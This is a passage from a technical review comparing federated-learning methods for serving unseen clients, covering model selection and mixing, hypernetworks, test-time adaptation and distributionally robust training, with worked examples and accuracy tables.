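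Licciardi trained on clients with very uneven classes and tested on ten held-out clients with more even ones. Every class in the held-out clients was familiar from training, so they are close to new mixtures of familiar data, although the paper calls them out-of-distribution. On CIFAR-10, with the less extreme of two training splits and moderately mixed test clients, the best RIPPLE variant scored 57.3 per cent. The best of three clustering baselines scored 56.3 per cent, using labels to choose its model. The spreads, two standard deviations over three runs, are 3.0 and 4.6 points respectively, so the two are about equal, which is still a useful result because RIPPLE uses no labels.

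However, the comparison leaves out FedAvg. For a client with nearly even classes, the correct RIPPLE weights are all close to 0.1, so the client gets roughly a plain average of the ten models, and a single global model might have done as well.

The same experiment shows that results on participating clients can be a poor guide to choosing a method for new ones. RIPPLE-HDB, a variant that merges similar clusters, had the highest CIFAR-10 accuracy of all methods on participating clients, at 64.9 per cent. On new clients it scored between 9.4 and 10.6 per cent, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Licciardi attributes the failure to many tiny clusters, which push each new client towards an overspecialised model.

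### Feeding client statistics into one shared model

Another approach trains a single model that takes a description of the client as an extra input. In *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (Brännvall, 2026), the client makes a table with one row per training example, containing the image's features and label. It runs PCA on this table and keeps only the 32 largest eigenvalues, which are the variances along the main directions, as its description. The client never sends these eigenvalues to anyone.

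The network appends these 32 numbers, $s_i$, to the features $f$ that its convolutional layers extract from an image. The next layer then computes

$$W_f f + W_s s_i + b$$

before its usual non-linear step. For a given client, $W_s s_i$ is constant, so conditioning amounts to giving each client its own offset in that layer. In the MNIST network this layer has 128 units. All other weights are the same for everyone, so the server has one model to maintain and the client one to download.

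Brännvall compared the method with an "oracle" that trains a separate model for each true group of clients. On CIFAR-10 clients that differed in both their labelling rules and the kinds of object in their data, the conditioned model averaged 93.7 per cent accuracy and the oracle 91.5. With two groups that differed in their classes, cutting each client's data from 4,000 to 200 examples left accuracy almost unchanged, at 86.2 and 86.8 per cent. This is partly because Brännvall pooled all the clients' data to train the conditioned model, so the model did not have less data to train on.

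A new client without labels could not use this method, since the labels are part of the table. Even with labels, the results might not carry over to new clients. In one experiment, groups of clients used different permutations of the class labels. If $Z$ is a client's table, permuting its labels only reorders the label columns, which gives $ZQ$ for a permutation matrix $Q$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ becomes $Q^\top \Sigma Q$, which has the same eigenvalues. The 32 numbers therefore contain no information about which permutation a client uses.

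Yet with two permutations on MNIST, the conditioned model reached 99.2 per cent accuracy, while FedAvg reached 49.5. The images did not reveal the permutation either. Each client's random sample of images probably gave it slightly different eigenvalues, which the model learned to use to identify each training client. This is easy with few clients, and Brännvall's settings with the most data per client have only five clients per group. The model would not recognise a new client's eigenvalues, so it would have no basis for choosing the right permutation. The method may generalise better for other kinds of difference between clients, which do change the eigenvalues. But Brännvall tested clients on new examples matching their own training data, which can't show whether the model learned a general rule or memorised the training clients.

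### Generating a model from a description

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. Liang and Tay (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Multi-Scale Personalization for Federated Learning*, use one in FRAMP, a method designed for clients that differ in computing power as well as data. Each client passes its inputs through a randomly initialised network and averages the results into a descriptor $v_n$, for example of 128 numbers. The client sends the descriptor to the server once, and needs no labels to compute it. The server's hypernetwork $H$ then produces a full set of weights,

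$$\omega_n = H(v_n;\varphi).$$

If a client can handle only 1/64 of the full model, the server sends it the 1/64 of the weights with the largest absolute values. The client trains these weights on its labelled data and returns the change. The server then adjusts the hypernetwork's parameters, $\varphi$, to move the hypernetwork's output in the direction of that change, so every client's training improves the hypernetwork, and clients with similar descriptors get similar models.

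Once FRAMP is trained, a new client needs only a descriptor to get a model. Liang and Tay held out 20 of 100 clients, spread evenly over four model sizes, and report that accuracy on them was close to FRAMP's accuracy when all clients took part in training. They show these results only in a chart, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The held-out clients came from the same random split by label as the others. Yuan and colleagues found that such splits nearly hide the participation gap even for a single global model, so a small loss here is weak evidence that the generator handles new clients well.

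In another test, Liang and Tay left out every client with the smallest model size. FRAMP lost accuracy on those clients but still did better than the other methods. However, this tested unfamiliar hardware limits, and the clients' data were no more unusual than before.

When Liang and Tay replaced the descriptor with an arbitrary code for each participating client, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.5 per cent. Most of the accuracy on these clients therefore does not depend on describing their data, but a new client would have no trained code.

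Earlier hypernetwork methods need labelled data from a new client. pFedHN, from 2021, learns a separate vector for each training client, and a new client must fit its own vector on labelled data. PeFLL replaces this fitting with a second network that computes the vector in one pass, but still from labelled examples. FRAMP's descriptor needs no labels, but it loses detail because it is only an average. A hospital with an even mix of two kinds of scan could have the same descriptor as one whose scans are all halfway between them, and both would get the same model.

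### Labels, data sent and unfamiliar clients

The table compares the approaches for a client that arrives after training. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because none of the experiments above measured accuracy at increasing distances from the training support.

| Approach | Needs labels? | Sent to the server | Far from the training support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select by loss (IFCA) | Yes | Nothing, if the client chooses locally | Returns the least bad model; a high loss would reveal the poor fit |
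| Select by update (CFL) | Yes | A weight update at each level | Follows the more similar branch, however dissimilar |
| Select by profile (FEROMA, FLUX) | No, except for shifts in $P(Y\mid X)$ | 20 numbers | Returns the nearest model without warning |
| Mix by loss (FedEM) | Yes | Nothing, if the client fits locally | Returns a mixture of existing models; a high loss would reveal the poor fit |
| Mix by wavelet statistics (RIPPLE) | No | 10,416 numbers for CIFAR images | Returns a mixture of existing models without warning |
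| Condition on statistics (Brännvall) | Yes | Nothing | Applies an offset that training never tested |
| Generate from a descriptor (FRAMP) | No | About 128 numbers | Produces weights that training never tested |

The earlier example of a single weight, where the best value is 2.0 for A at 1.5 tesla and 4.0 for B at 3 tesla, also shows how selecting, mixing and generating differ. The best value for the 2-tesla hospital is 2.8, so selecting A's model gives an extra error of 0.64. A mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B gives exactly 2.8 and no extra error. A generator that has learned a straight line from field strength to weight produces 2.67, with an extra error of about 0.02.

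For the hospital with a stronger scanner and a best value of 6.0, selecting B's model gave an error of 4. Mixing can't do better, because positive weights that add up to 1 can't produce a value above 4.0. If the scanner works at 7 tesla, the generator extends its line to 9.33, which gives an error of 11.1. If the best value had been 9.0, the error would have been 0.11 for the generator and 25 for B's model. A generator can therefore produce values outside the training clients' range, but this helps only if the pattern it learned continues there. Conditioning carries the same risk, since unusually large statistics produce an unusually large offset.

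Averaging or generating the millions of weights in a real network may produce a model that works for no client. Selection returns a model that some client has trained and used, so it is the more cautious choice for a new client very different from those seen in training. Averaging and generating are more useful for a client that falls between familiar ones.

A shared model should also be able to take label-free statistics as its extra input. A new client would then need no labels, as with FRAMP, and would send nothing because its statistics would stay on the device. Brännvall expects that leaving out the labels would preserve sensitivity to differences in inputs but reduce sensitivity to label and concept shifts. Checking whether such a model had learned more than how to identify individual clients would require training it with many clients and testing it on clients held out by scanner,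 style or some other property of their inputs.

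## Does adapting to unlabelled test data work better?

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model using the new client's own unlabelled data, so it isn't limited to the models the server already has. In the label-free part of a direct comparison on handwritten digits, the adaptation method CoLA came within 1.5 percentage points of FEROMA when clients differed little, and trailed it by up to 4.4 points when they differed more. In other experiments, adaptation greatly improved results on blurred or noisy images but often made them worse when the mix of classes changed. Without labels, the model can learn only from its own predictions, with no way to identify the wrong ones.

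### How a wrong answer becomes more confident

Many adaptation methods minimise the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to class $i$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain. The method relies on confident predictions usually being correct, so that making the model more confident on new data should also make it more accurate.

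Suppose a model's predicted probabilities for a scan are 0.5 for no cancer, 0.3 for a slow-growing cancer and 0.2 for an aggressive one. To lower the entropy $H$, a training step changes the score of class $i$ in proportion to $p_i(\ln p_i + H)$, which raises the score for no cancer and lowers the other two. With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| | No cancer | Slow-growing | Aggressive | Entropy |
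|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| After one step | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| After five steps | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13 if the patient has no cancer, but rises from 1.20 to 2.60 if the patient has the slow-growing cancer. The steps are the same in both cases because the formula does not use the correct label.

### Small and unbalanced batches

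Real methods change the model's weights instead of the scores, so a step taken for one scan also affects the others. For example, a method might adjust only one offset per class, shared by all ten scans in a batch. The model gives nine scans the probabilities above and the tenth 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, correctly favouring a slow-growing cancer. The nine scans dominate the average, and after three steps the model also classifies the tenth as "no cancer". With five scans of each kind, their effects would cancel out and no prediction would change.

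Errors are also more likely to make up at least half of a small batch by chance. If a model has an independent 20 per cent chance of error on each scan, this happens in about 3 per cent of batches of 10 and in fewer than one in a billion batches of 100.

A second common technique updates only the network's normalisation layers, which subtract the average value of each feature. It doesn't use entropy, but it has a similar weakness. Suppose a feature is +1 for cancer and −1 for healthy tissue. A balanced batch has an average of 0, so subtraction changes nothing. But when most scans in a batch show cancer, subtraction weakens the evidence for it. With nine cancers and one healthy scan, the average is 0.8, so the cancers' value falls from 1 to 0.2.

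*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists confident mistakes and collapse under label shift among the failures of entropy methods. Some of the remedies it describes skip unreliable examples. Another, SHOT, makes each prediction confident while keeping the average prediction over the batch spread across classes. That prevents collapse, but it would push a specialist clinic's predictions towards diseases that its patients rarely have.

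### FedTHE+ mixes a shared and a personal classifier

Jiang and Lin (2022), in *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, limited what adaptation can change. As in FedROD, each client's network has a shared head and a personal one. For each test image, their method FedTHE mixes the two heads' outputs:

$$\hat y = e\,\hat y^{\,g} + (1-e)\,\hat y^{\,l}.$$

Only the number $e$, between 0 and 1, has to be found. FedTHE balances two aims. The first is low entropy. The second is to favour the head whose training data resemble the test data, by minimising

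$$e\,\lVert h' - h^g\rVert + (1-e)\,\lVert h' - h^l\rVert,$$

where $h^g$ and $h^l$ are the average features of the federation's and the client's training data, and $h'$ is a running average of test features. If the distances are 4 and 2, this equals $2 + 2e$ and favours the personal head. Entropy gets more weight when the two heads agree, which is when a poor choice of $e$ does little damage.

FedTHE+ adds a round of fine-tuning with MEMO, a method that makes several altered copies of a test image and lowers the entropy of the average prediction across them. Jiang and Lin tested FedTHE and FedTHE+ on CIFAR-10 clients with very uneven class distributions. The test data were each client's own ordinary images, corrupted images, a newly collected set of images or other clients' images. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

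| Method | Own images | Corrupted | Newly collected | Other clients' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 64.3 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 64.3 |
| FedAvg, then MEMO | 67.5 | 54.0 | 53.6 | 66.9 |
| Personal model | 87.8 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 32.6 |
| Personal model, then MEMO | 88.2 | 80.9 | 81.6 | 28.3 |
| FedTHE | 89.6 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 57.1 |
| FedTHE+ | 90.6 | 82.7 | 81.9 | 58.3 |

MEMO lowered the personal model's accuracy on other clients' images by 4.3 points, because it made the model more confident in predictions that already favoured the wrong classes. FedTHE avoided most of this loss by relying more on the shared head, but plain FedAvg was more accurate on these images than either.

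Entropy worked poorly even for choosing $e$. When Jiang and Lin removed the comparison of features, accuracy on clients' own images dropped from about 88 to 71.4 per cent. Comparing features without entropy gave 87.4 per cent. So the useful information came mostly from average features, which are a simple kind of profile.

A new client without labels can't train a personal head, so FedTHE would have nothing to mix. The second row of the table is the best guide for such a client, and there adapting the shared model added between 1.9 and 3.5 points. FedTHE+ scored lower than the personal model (6.8 against 8.1 per cent) on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image classifiers get them wrong.

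### ATP and FedICON prepare for adaptation during training

In 2023, Bao and colleagues introduced ATP, which learns how fast each part of a model should adapt. During training, each client adapts the model without using its labels, then uses them to check whether adaptation helped. The federation uses the results to adjust a separate rate for each part of the model. At test time, a client uses the learned rates to adapt the model to its unlabelled data.

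The rates suit the kind of shift the federation learned them on. Bao and colleagues found that rates learned under feature shift hurt accuracy under label shift, and vice versa. This makes sense because a new scanner mainly requires changing how the network processes images, while a new patient mix requires changing how readily it predicts each class. A federation whose hospitals differ only in their scanners would learn to adjust the image processing, and would then do the same at a new hospital that has a familiar scanner but unusual patients.

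Li and colleagues included ATP in their main experiments, where clients' data also changed during training. On MNIST, ATP averaged 72.1 per cent, against 71.8 for FedAvg, but its spread was about twice as large. On CIFAR-100, it scored 16.7 per cent, against FedAvg's 28.2. ATP did better when clients' data changed more often. When MNIST clients differed most, its accuracy rose from 59.1 per cent with 5 changes in 20 rounds to 70.4 with 20, while FedAvg's rose from 63.5 to 68.6. More changes may have given ATP more varied shifts to learn its rates from.

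Tan and colleagues presented FedICON in the same year. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to inputs that should count as alike and different features to the rest. FedICON uses the differences between clients to learn features that stay stable across them, then adapts at test time with a self-supervised task. Rajib, Iftee and colleagues (2025) object in *FedCTTA* that this training requires too much computation for weak devices. None of the later comparisons in this section include FedICON, so it is hard to say how it would rank.

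### FedCTTA lets similar clients adapt together

A client that adapts alone has little data, but averaging its model with those of very different clients can undo its progress. FedCTTA therefore adapts and averages in turn, with larger weights for clients whose models behave alike. In each round:

1. Each client adapts its model on a batch of unlabelled images, by minimising entropy or by updating the normalisation layers.
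2. The server compares the models by their average outputs $\mu_i$ on a set of random noise images, which contain nobody's data.
3. Client $i$ receives an average of all models, in which client $j$'s model has a weight proportional to $e^{-\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert}$.

This is the same softmax of distances as in FEROMA, but the distances are between models' outputs instead of data profiles. If three clients' average outputs are (2, 1, 0), (2, 1, 0.5) and (0, 1, 3), the first client's distances are 0, 0.5 and 3.6. Its new model is then an average of the three clients' models, with weights of about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.02.

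Rajib and colleagues tested FedCTTA with 20 clients on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The starting models were trained on the uncorrupted images, so every client was unseen. The type of corruption changed over time, and at any moment the clients were in four groups, each with a different corruption. These are the accuracies with entropy minimisation, in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
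|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.5 | 30.2 |
| Each client adapts alone | 63.8 | 52.9 |
| Adaptation with FedAvg | 61.2 | 51.6 |
| FedCTTA | 66.2 | 64.8 |

Adapting alone accounts for more than half of the gain on both datasets. Plain averaging made results slightly worse, while averaging by similarity added 2.4 and 12 points on the two datasets. When all clients had the same corruption at the same time, FedAvg came within 2 points of FedCTTA, so the similarity weights matter mainly when clients differ.

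In a smaller test with three groups of clients, two groups with different schedules had snow-like corruption at the same time. The weights between them rose at that point, even though the server received only outputs on noise. Replacing Euclidean distance with other measures reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.2 to about 61.6 per cent, close to that of plain averaging. These measures may have produced distances so similar that the softmax gave every client nearly the same weight.

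Batches of 20 or 50 images worked better than batches of 10 or 100. Small batches made the updates unstable, and large ones contained more than one type of corruption. Averaging less often reduced accuracy, so a client must stay in contact with the server and other clients. FEROMA sends a new client one model and needs no further contact.

Rajib and colleagues did not vary the mix of classes between clients, so their gains apply only to changes in image quality.

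### Fed-ADE sets the speed of adaptation

A learning rate that is too low leaves the model behind when data change, and one that is too high ruins it. Park, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Fed-ADE*, set the rate for each client and each time step from an estimate of how much the client's data have just changed:

$$\eta = \eta_{\min} + (\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min})\,S.$$

The signal $S$ lies between 0 and 1 and is the average of two parts. One part compares the model's average class probabilities on the current batch with those on the previous batch. The other compares the average features of the same two batches. Both use cosine distance, and Park and colleagues halve the second distance.

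Suppose the average probabilities change from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the cosine similarity between the average features is 0.9. The two parts of $S$ are then 0.24 and 0.05, so $S$ is 0.14. With the learning rate limits used for images, 0.000005 and 0.0001, the learning rate is about 0.000019, nearly four times the minimum.

Fed-ADE estimates how common each class now is, rather than minimising entropy, and then trains on the client's original labelled data with the classes reweighted to match. Suppose a model flags 90 per cent of cancers and 20 per cent of healthy scans. If it flags 34 per cent of a new batch, the share of cancers $x$ must satisfy $0.9x + 0.2(1-x) = 0.34$, which gives 20 per cent. The method is a sensible way to handle a change in $P(Y)$, but it assumes that the model's error rates stay the same. A new scanner could change them and make the estimate wrong.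 The client also needs labelled data that resemble the original training data.

With 100 clients and 100 time steps, Park and colleagues found that Fed-ADE usually did slightly better than the best fixed rate. When CIFAR-10 clients' class mix changed steadily, Fed-ADE reached 73.8 per cent, against 70.8 for the best of three fixed rates and 63.8 for the highest rate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it beat the best fixed rate by only 0.5 points. In one of the 20 settings, a fixed rate did better, at 72.8 per cent against 72.2. Fed-ADE's main benefit is probably that it avoids very bad rates. On a text task, it scored 95.8 per cent, against 24.6 for the highest fixed rate. The main comparison omits a model that never adapts, so it doesn't show how much adaptation itself added.

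New clients face a further problem because $S$ measures how much the data have changed since the previous batch, not how far they are from the training data. A hospital that has always used a 0.5-tesla scanner would have stable data and a low $S$, so its model would adapt slowly even if it fitted the scans badly.

### Adapting prompts instead of models

Vision-language models such as CLIP have one network for images and another for text. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. A method can replace the words before the class name with a list of adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, and leave both networks unchanged. In the federated experiments below, clients exchange as few as 2,048 numbers.

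*FedRAPP* (Hasan, Iftee and colleagues, 2026) combined seven existing federated methods with four ways of adapting prompts. In the harder setting, no two of the ten clients shared a class. The table gives the average percentage accuracy for that setting over nine image datasets.

| Way of adapting | Each client alone | FedAvg | FedCTTA | FedRAPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 19.2 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 34.3 |
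| DART | 66.0 | 27.8 | 35.6 | 36.9 |
| SwapPrompt | 66.4 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 67.1 |
| AdaPrompt | 66.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 | 67.7 |

TPT minimises entropy over altered copies of each image. When clients applied it repeatedly to the same prompt, errors built up and accuracy fell to 19.2 per cent. Averaging with other clients recovered part of the loss. DART adjusts a separate text prompt for each class as well as an image prompt, and averaging made its accuracy far worse. With the two stable methods, most existing federated methods did no better than clients working alone, and FedCTTA did slightly worse.

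FedRAPP tries to average only updates that look reliable. It scores each client's update by

$$r = z(D) - 0.5\,z(H_{\text{post}}) - 0.25\,z(Q),$$

where $D$ is the drop in entropy, $H_{\text{post}}$ the entropy after adaptation and $Q$ a measure of how far the prompt moved. The function $z$ puts the three quantities on a common scale across clients. The server keeps a running average of each client's prompts, and gives more weight to clients with reliable updates that point in a similar direction. Each client then receives a mixture of 40 per cent its own prompt and 60 per cent the weighted average.

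The reliability score has the same weakness as entropy. In the cancer example, entropy fell from 1.03 to 0.45 whether the prediction was right or wrong, so a confident mistake would raise the score as much as a real improvement. The running average may matter more, since it was the most useful component when Hasan and colleagues tested each one alone.

FedRAPP beat clients adapting alone with AdaPrompt by 1.2 points, averaged across nine datasets. Hasan and colleagues had tuned FedRAPP's settings on three of those datasets, where its average lead was 1.9 points. On the other six, its average lead was 0.8 points.

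In *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues present COTE, a method in which each client starts adapting from CLIP's original prompt, a global prompt from the federation or a personal prompt. If the predicted classes are spread evenly, COTE uses the global prompt for images on which CLIP is confident and the original prompt for the rest. If a few classes dominate, it uses the personal prompt.

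The next table shows accuracy on other clients' images, in per cent. The two entropy methods, TENT and TPT, started from the personal prompt.

| Dataset | Global prompt | Personal prompt | TENT | TPT | COTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3 | 22.1 | 9.4 | 19.2 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | 37.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Caltech-101 | 92.8 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.2 | 89.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 88.2 | 54.9 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 62.3 |
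| Food-101 | 74.8 | 34.6 | 29.4 | 28.7 | 58.5 |

TENT made the personal prompt less accurate on four of the five datasets. COTE did much better than TENT, but the global prompt, with no adaptation, had the highest accuracy on all five. Personal prompts were far more accurate on clients' own images, so COTE had the best overall average on every dataset.

### CoLA against FEROMA

In CoLA, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, devices share short vectors of knowledge about the conditions they have encountered, and each device uses the relevant vectors to adjust its own model. CoLA was not designed for federated learning, but Li and colleagues compared it with FEROMA on MNIST. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three levels of difference between clients, each averaged over three frequencies of drift.

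| Kind of shift | CoLA, low | FEROMA, low | CoLA, medium | FEROMA, medium | CoLA, high | FEROMA, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P(X)$ | 88.6 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 86.6 | 83.1 | 86.0 |
| $P(Y)$ | 97.5 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
| $P(X\mid Y)$ | 87.2 | 88.7 | 84.3 | 88.7 | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| $P(Y\mid X)$ | 84.3 | 89.6 | 77.9 | 88.9 | 78.3 | 88.2 |

In the first three rows, FEROMA leads by 0.4 to 1.5 points at the low level and by 2.9 to 4.0 at the high level. Some of these gaps are no larger than the spread between runs, which reached 7.6 points for CoLA in one setting. In the last row, where the gaps are much larger, FEROMA had known association, meaning that Li and colleagues gave each client the correct model. That row therefore does not compare two label-free methods.

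CoLA's accuracy was much closer to FEROMA's than to FedAvg's. At the high level of $P(X)$ shift, FedAvg averaged 55.9 per cent, so CoLA improved on it by 27 points and FEROMA by 30. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to training, since CoLA does not address data that change before deployment.

The last row suggests that adaptation may not explain all of CoLA's lead over FedAvg. In that row, CoLA scored 78.3 per cent at the high level and FedAvg 56.9. Unlabelled images can't reveal this kind of shift, so CoLA's advantage must come from something else, probably the models it started with. If so, the two methods differ in both their starting models and what they do at test time, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

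### Assigning a model and then adapting it

Li and colleagues suggest combining FEROMA with test-time adaptation. A client could start from the model FEROMA assigns and then adapt it on unlabelled data, but they left this to future work. The assigned model should be a better starting point than a global one, because entropy minimisation works best when most predictions are already correct.

FedTHE+ provides some indirect support. On other clients' images, MEMO lowered accuracy by 4.3 points when it started from the personal model, but raised it by 1.2 points when it started from the better mix of heads chosen by FedTHE. The gain was small, however, and FedTHE mixes only two heads, whereas FEROMA chooses among many whole models.

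Adaptation could also make a bad assignment worse, because a specialised model may make wrong predictions with high confidence on unfamiliar images. Adaptation seems most promising for clients at a moderate distance from the training profiles, since very close clients have little need to adapt and there is little reason to trust the predictions for very distant ones. Fed-ADE's rule could use this distance in place of its measure of recent change, although no one seems to have tried this.

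A direct test would compare FedAvg and FEROMA-assigned models on unseen clients, running each model with and without the same adaptation method. This would show whether adaptation helps a client that already has a suitable model. The test should include clients with new image conditions and clients with an unusual mix of classes, since adaptation has so far affected these two groups very differently.

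## Can one global model be trained to hold up on unseen clients?

A single global model can be trained to be more reliable on unseen clients, but every guarantee holds only if their data differs from the training data by no more than a set limit. When researchers trained on some image styles and tested on another, two recent methods beat FedAvg by 1 to 7 percentage points. Much of one method's lead came from its training set-up rather than its new components. Starting from a better pretrained network seems to help more than using either method.

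### Training for the worst mixture

FedAvg gives more weight to training clients with more data. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object that the model's future users may form a quite different mixture. They treat the mixture as unknown and minimise the loss on the worst one:

$$\min_h \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{p} \lambda_k L_k(h).$$

Here $L_k(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ on client $k$, the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixtures to prepare for. If $\Lambda$ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all its weight on a single client, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Agnostic training then minimises the loss of the worst-off client.

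Mohri and colleagues give an example of two clients with equal amounts of data and identical inputs. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Three quarters of the pooled labels are 1, so standard training produces a model that assigns that label a probability of 0.75.

| Training | Probability of label 1 | Loss, client 1 | Loss, client 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
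| Standard | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Agnostic | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Agnostic training lowers the worst client loss from $\ln(4/\sqrt{3})$ to $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), and more data would not close this gap for standard training. But client 1's loss more than doubles. Client 2's labels are random, with both values equally likely, so no model can bring its loss below $\ln 2$. Agnostic training therefore makes the model much worse for client 1 in exchange for a small improvement for client 2. A hospital with unreliable labels could make the model worse for the rest of a federation in the same way.

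A limit on the loss that holds for every training client also holds for every mixture of them, but it doesn't guarantee anything about other clients. In the earlier example, where the best values are 2.0 for A and 4.0 for B, agnostic training picks 3.0, which gives each hospital an extra error of 1.0. FedAvg picks 2.2. For a new hospital with a best value of 6.0, the extra error is 9 with agnostic training and 14.4 with FedAvg. For one with a best value of 1.0, it is 4 with agnostic training and 1.4 with FedAvg. Both new hospitals lie outside the training support, and agnostic training's extra error exceeds the limit of 1.0 for each.

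With finite data, the theoretical bound also depends on the client with the fewest examples. Phones typically have only a few hundred examples, so *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) mixes groups of clients instead of individual clients. This tightens the bound, but the bound then applies to mixtures of whole groups and may not cover a client that differs from the rest of its group.

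### A ball around the training data

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Wasserstein Robust Federated Learning*, extend the guarantee beyond mixtures. Their method, WAFL, prepares for every distribution $Q$ within a Wasserstein distance $\rho$ of the pooled training data $\hat P_\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q:\, W_2(Q,\hat P_\lambda)\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\,[\ell(z,\theta)].$$

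These distributions form a "ball" with the training data at its centre. A large enough ball contains all the mixtures that agnostic training covers. The server can also move the centre towards a known target by changing the clients' weights $\lambda$.

No computer can search through all these distributions directly, so WAFL uses an equivalent form of the problem that works on one example at a time. It replaces the loss on each training example $z$ by

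$$\phi_\gamma(z,\theta) = \sup_\zeta \left[\ell(\zeta,\theta) - \gamma\, d^2(\zeta,z)\right].$$

The client looks for an altered example $\zeta$ with a high loss, with a penalty for distance from $z$, and trains on $\zeta$ instead of $z$. A larger $\gamma$ keeps the alterations smaller. Training is otherwise much the same as in FedAvg.

The search slows training. If it takes ten gradient steps per example, each training step needs about eleven times as many gradient calculations. The search is also reliable only if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough. Nguyen and colleagues therefore set $\gamma$ by hand, so the user controls the size of the ball only indirectly.

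A wider ball can also give a guarantee that is too weak to be useful. Suppose 90 per cent of the training data lie at 2.0 and 10 per cent at 4.0, and the loss is the squared distance from the model's value. FedAvg gives a value of 2.2, which has an average loss of 0.36 and a worst loss of $(0.6+\rho)^2$ within a ball of radius $\rho$. The radius has to be 3.85 to include a hospital with all its data at 6.0. The guarantee is then that the loss is at most 19.8, while the hospital's actual loss is 14.4. A broader guarantee also need not come with a better model. In this example, 2.2 remains the best value for every radius, so robust training would not change the model, although it does change image classifiers.

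The choice of distance also matters. Turning a digit upside down changes many of its pixels, so a ball defined by pixel distance that is wide enough to contain upside-down digits would also contain many images that aren't digits.

One remedy is to give each client its own ball. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (2025) compares this with a single ball around the pooled data in a two-client example. When both approaches were equally likely to contain the true distribution, the single ball had a larger volume, so it guarded against more cases than necessary. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a different radius for each client and any mixture of distributions from the balls. A client with little data can then have a wide ball without widening everyone else's.

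Their probability guarantee still assumes that future data are a mixture of the training clients' true distributions. The balls allow for error in estimating those distributions from limited samples. If each of 20 balls has a 99 per cent chance of containing its client's true distribution, the chance that all 20 do is about 82 per cent. A new kind of client may fall inside the combined set, but the theorem gives no probability for that.

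### Certifying a model for an unseen network

Another option is to bound the error of a finished model without changing how it is trained. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2024) gives the example of a developer who can test an app only in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York. It treats each city's users as draws from a meta-distribution, a distribution over clients' data distributions.

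If the two cities had the same meta-distribution, the only problem would be sampling error. The experiments by Najafi and colleagues used 500 test clients with 1,000 examples each. If 5 per cent of those clients had error rates of 23 per cent or more, Najafi and colleagues' bound would guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 15 per cent of all clients have error rates of 30 per cent or more. With 20 hospitals instead of 500 clients, the margin for sampling error among clients would grow from 10 to 41 percentage points, so the bound would guarantee little.

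When the cities differ, the bound applies only if the distance between their meta-distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. Najafi and colleagues measure this distance in two ways, which cover different kinds of change.

An f-divergence covers changes in how common the existing types of client are. The server collects each test client's loss $\hat R_k$ and looks for the worst reweighting,

$$\max_{\alpha}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \hat R_k,$$

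where the weights $\alpha_k$ average about 1 and the average of $f(\alpha_k)$ is at most about $\varepsilon$. Suppose half the clients have an error rate of 5 per cent and half 15. With $f(\alpha) = (\alpha-1)^2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the worst weights are 0.5 and 1.5, so the average error could rise from 10 to 12.5 per cent, plus the allowance for sampling. No reweighting can raise it above 15, because this version assumes that New York has no type of user that is absent from Hong Kong.

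A bound based on a Wasserstein distance allows for new types of client. Each test client reports the model's highest loss on any distribution within some radius of its own data, and the server divides a total budget of about $K\varepsilon$ among the radii to make the average of these losses as high as possible. If small changes in the data raise the model's loss only slightly, the bound stays low. This version requires repeated queries to each client, and the theorem covers only the average loss, not the share of clients with high losses.

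The main obstacle is knowing $\varepsilon$. Najafi and colleagues assume it is known, and point out that certification is impossible without some such limit. We can't tell from Hong Kong data alone how different New York is. Unlabelled data from New York could help estimate the change in inputs, but not a change in how users label them. The bound also requires labelled test data from clients drawn independently from the first network, and a loss with a fixed maximum, such as the error rate. The model's losses would look too low on clients it was trained on, so it seems safer to use clients held out of training.

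### Leaving one domain out

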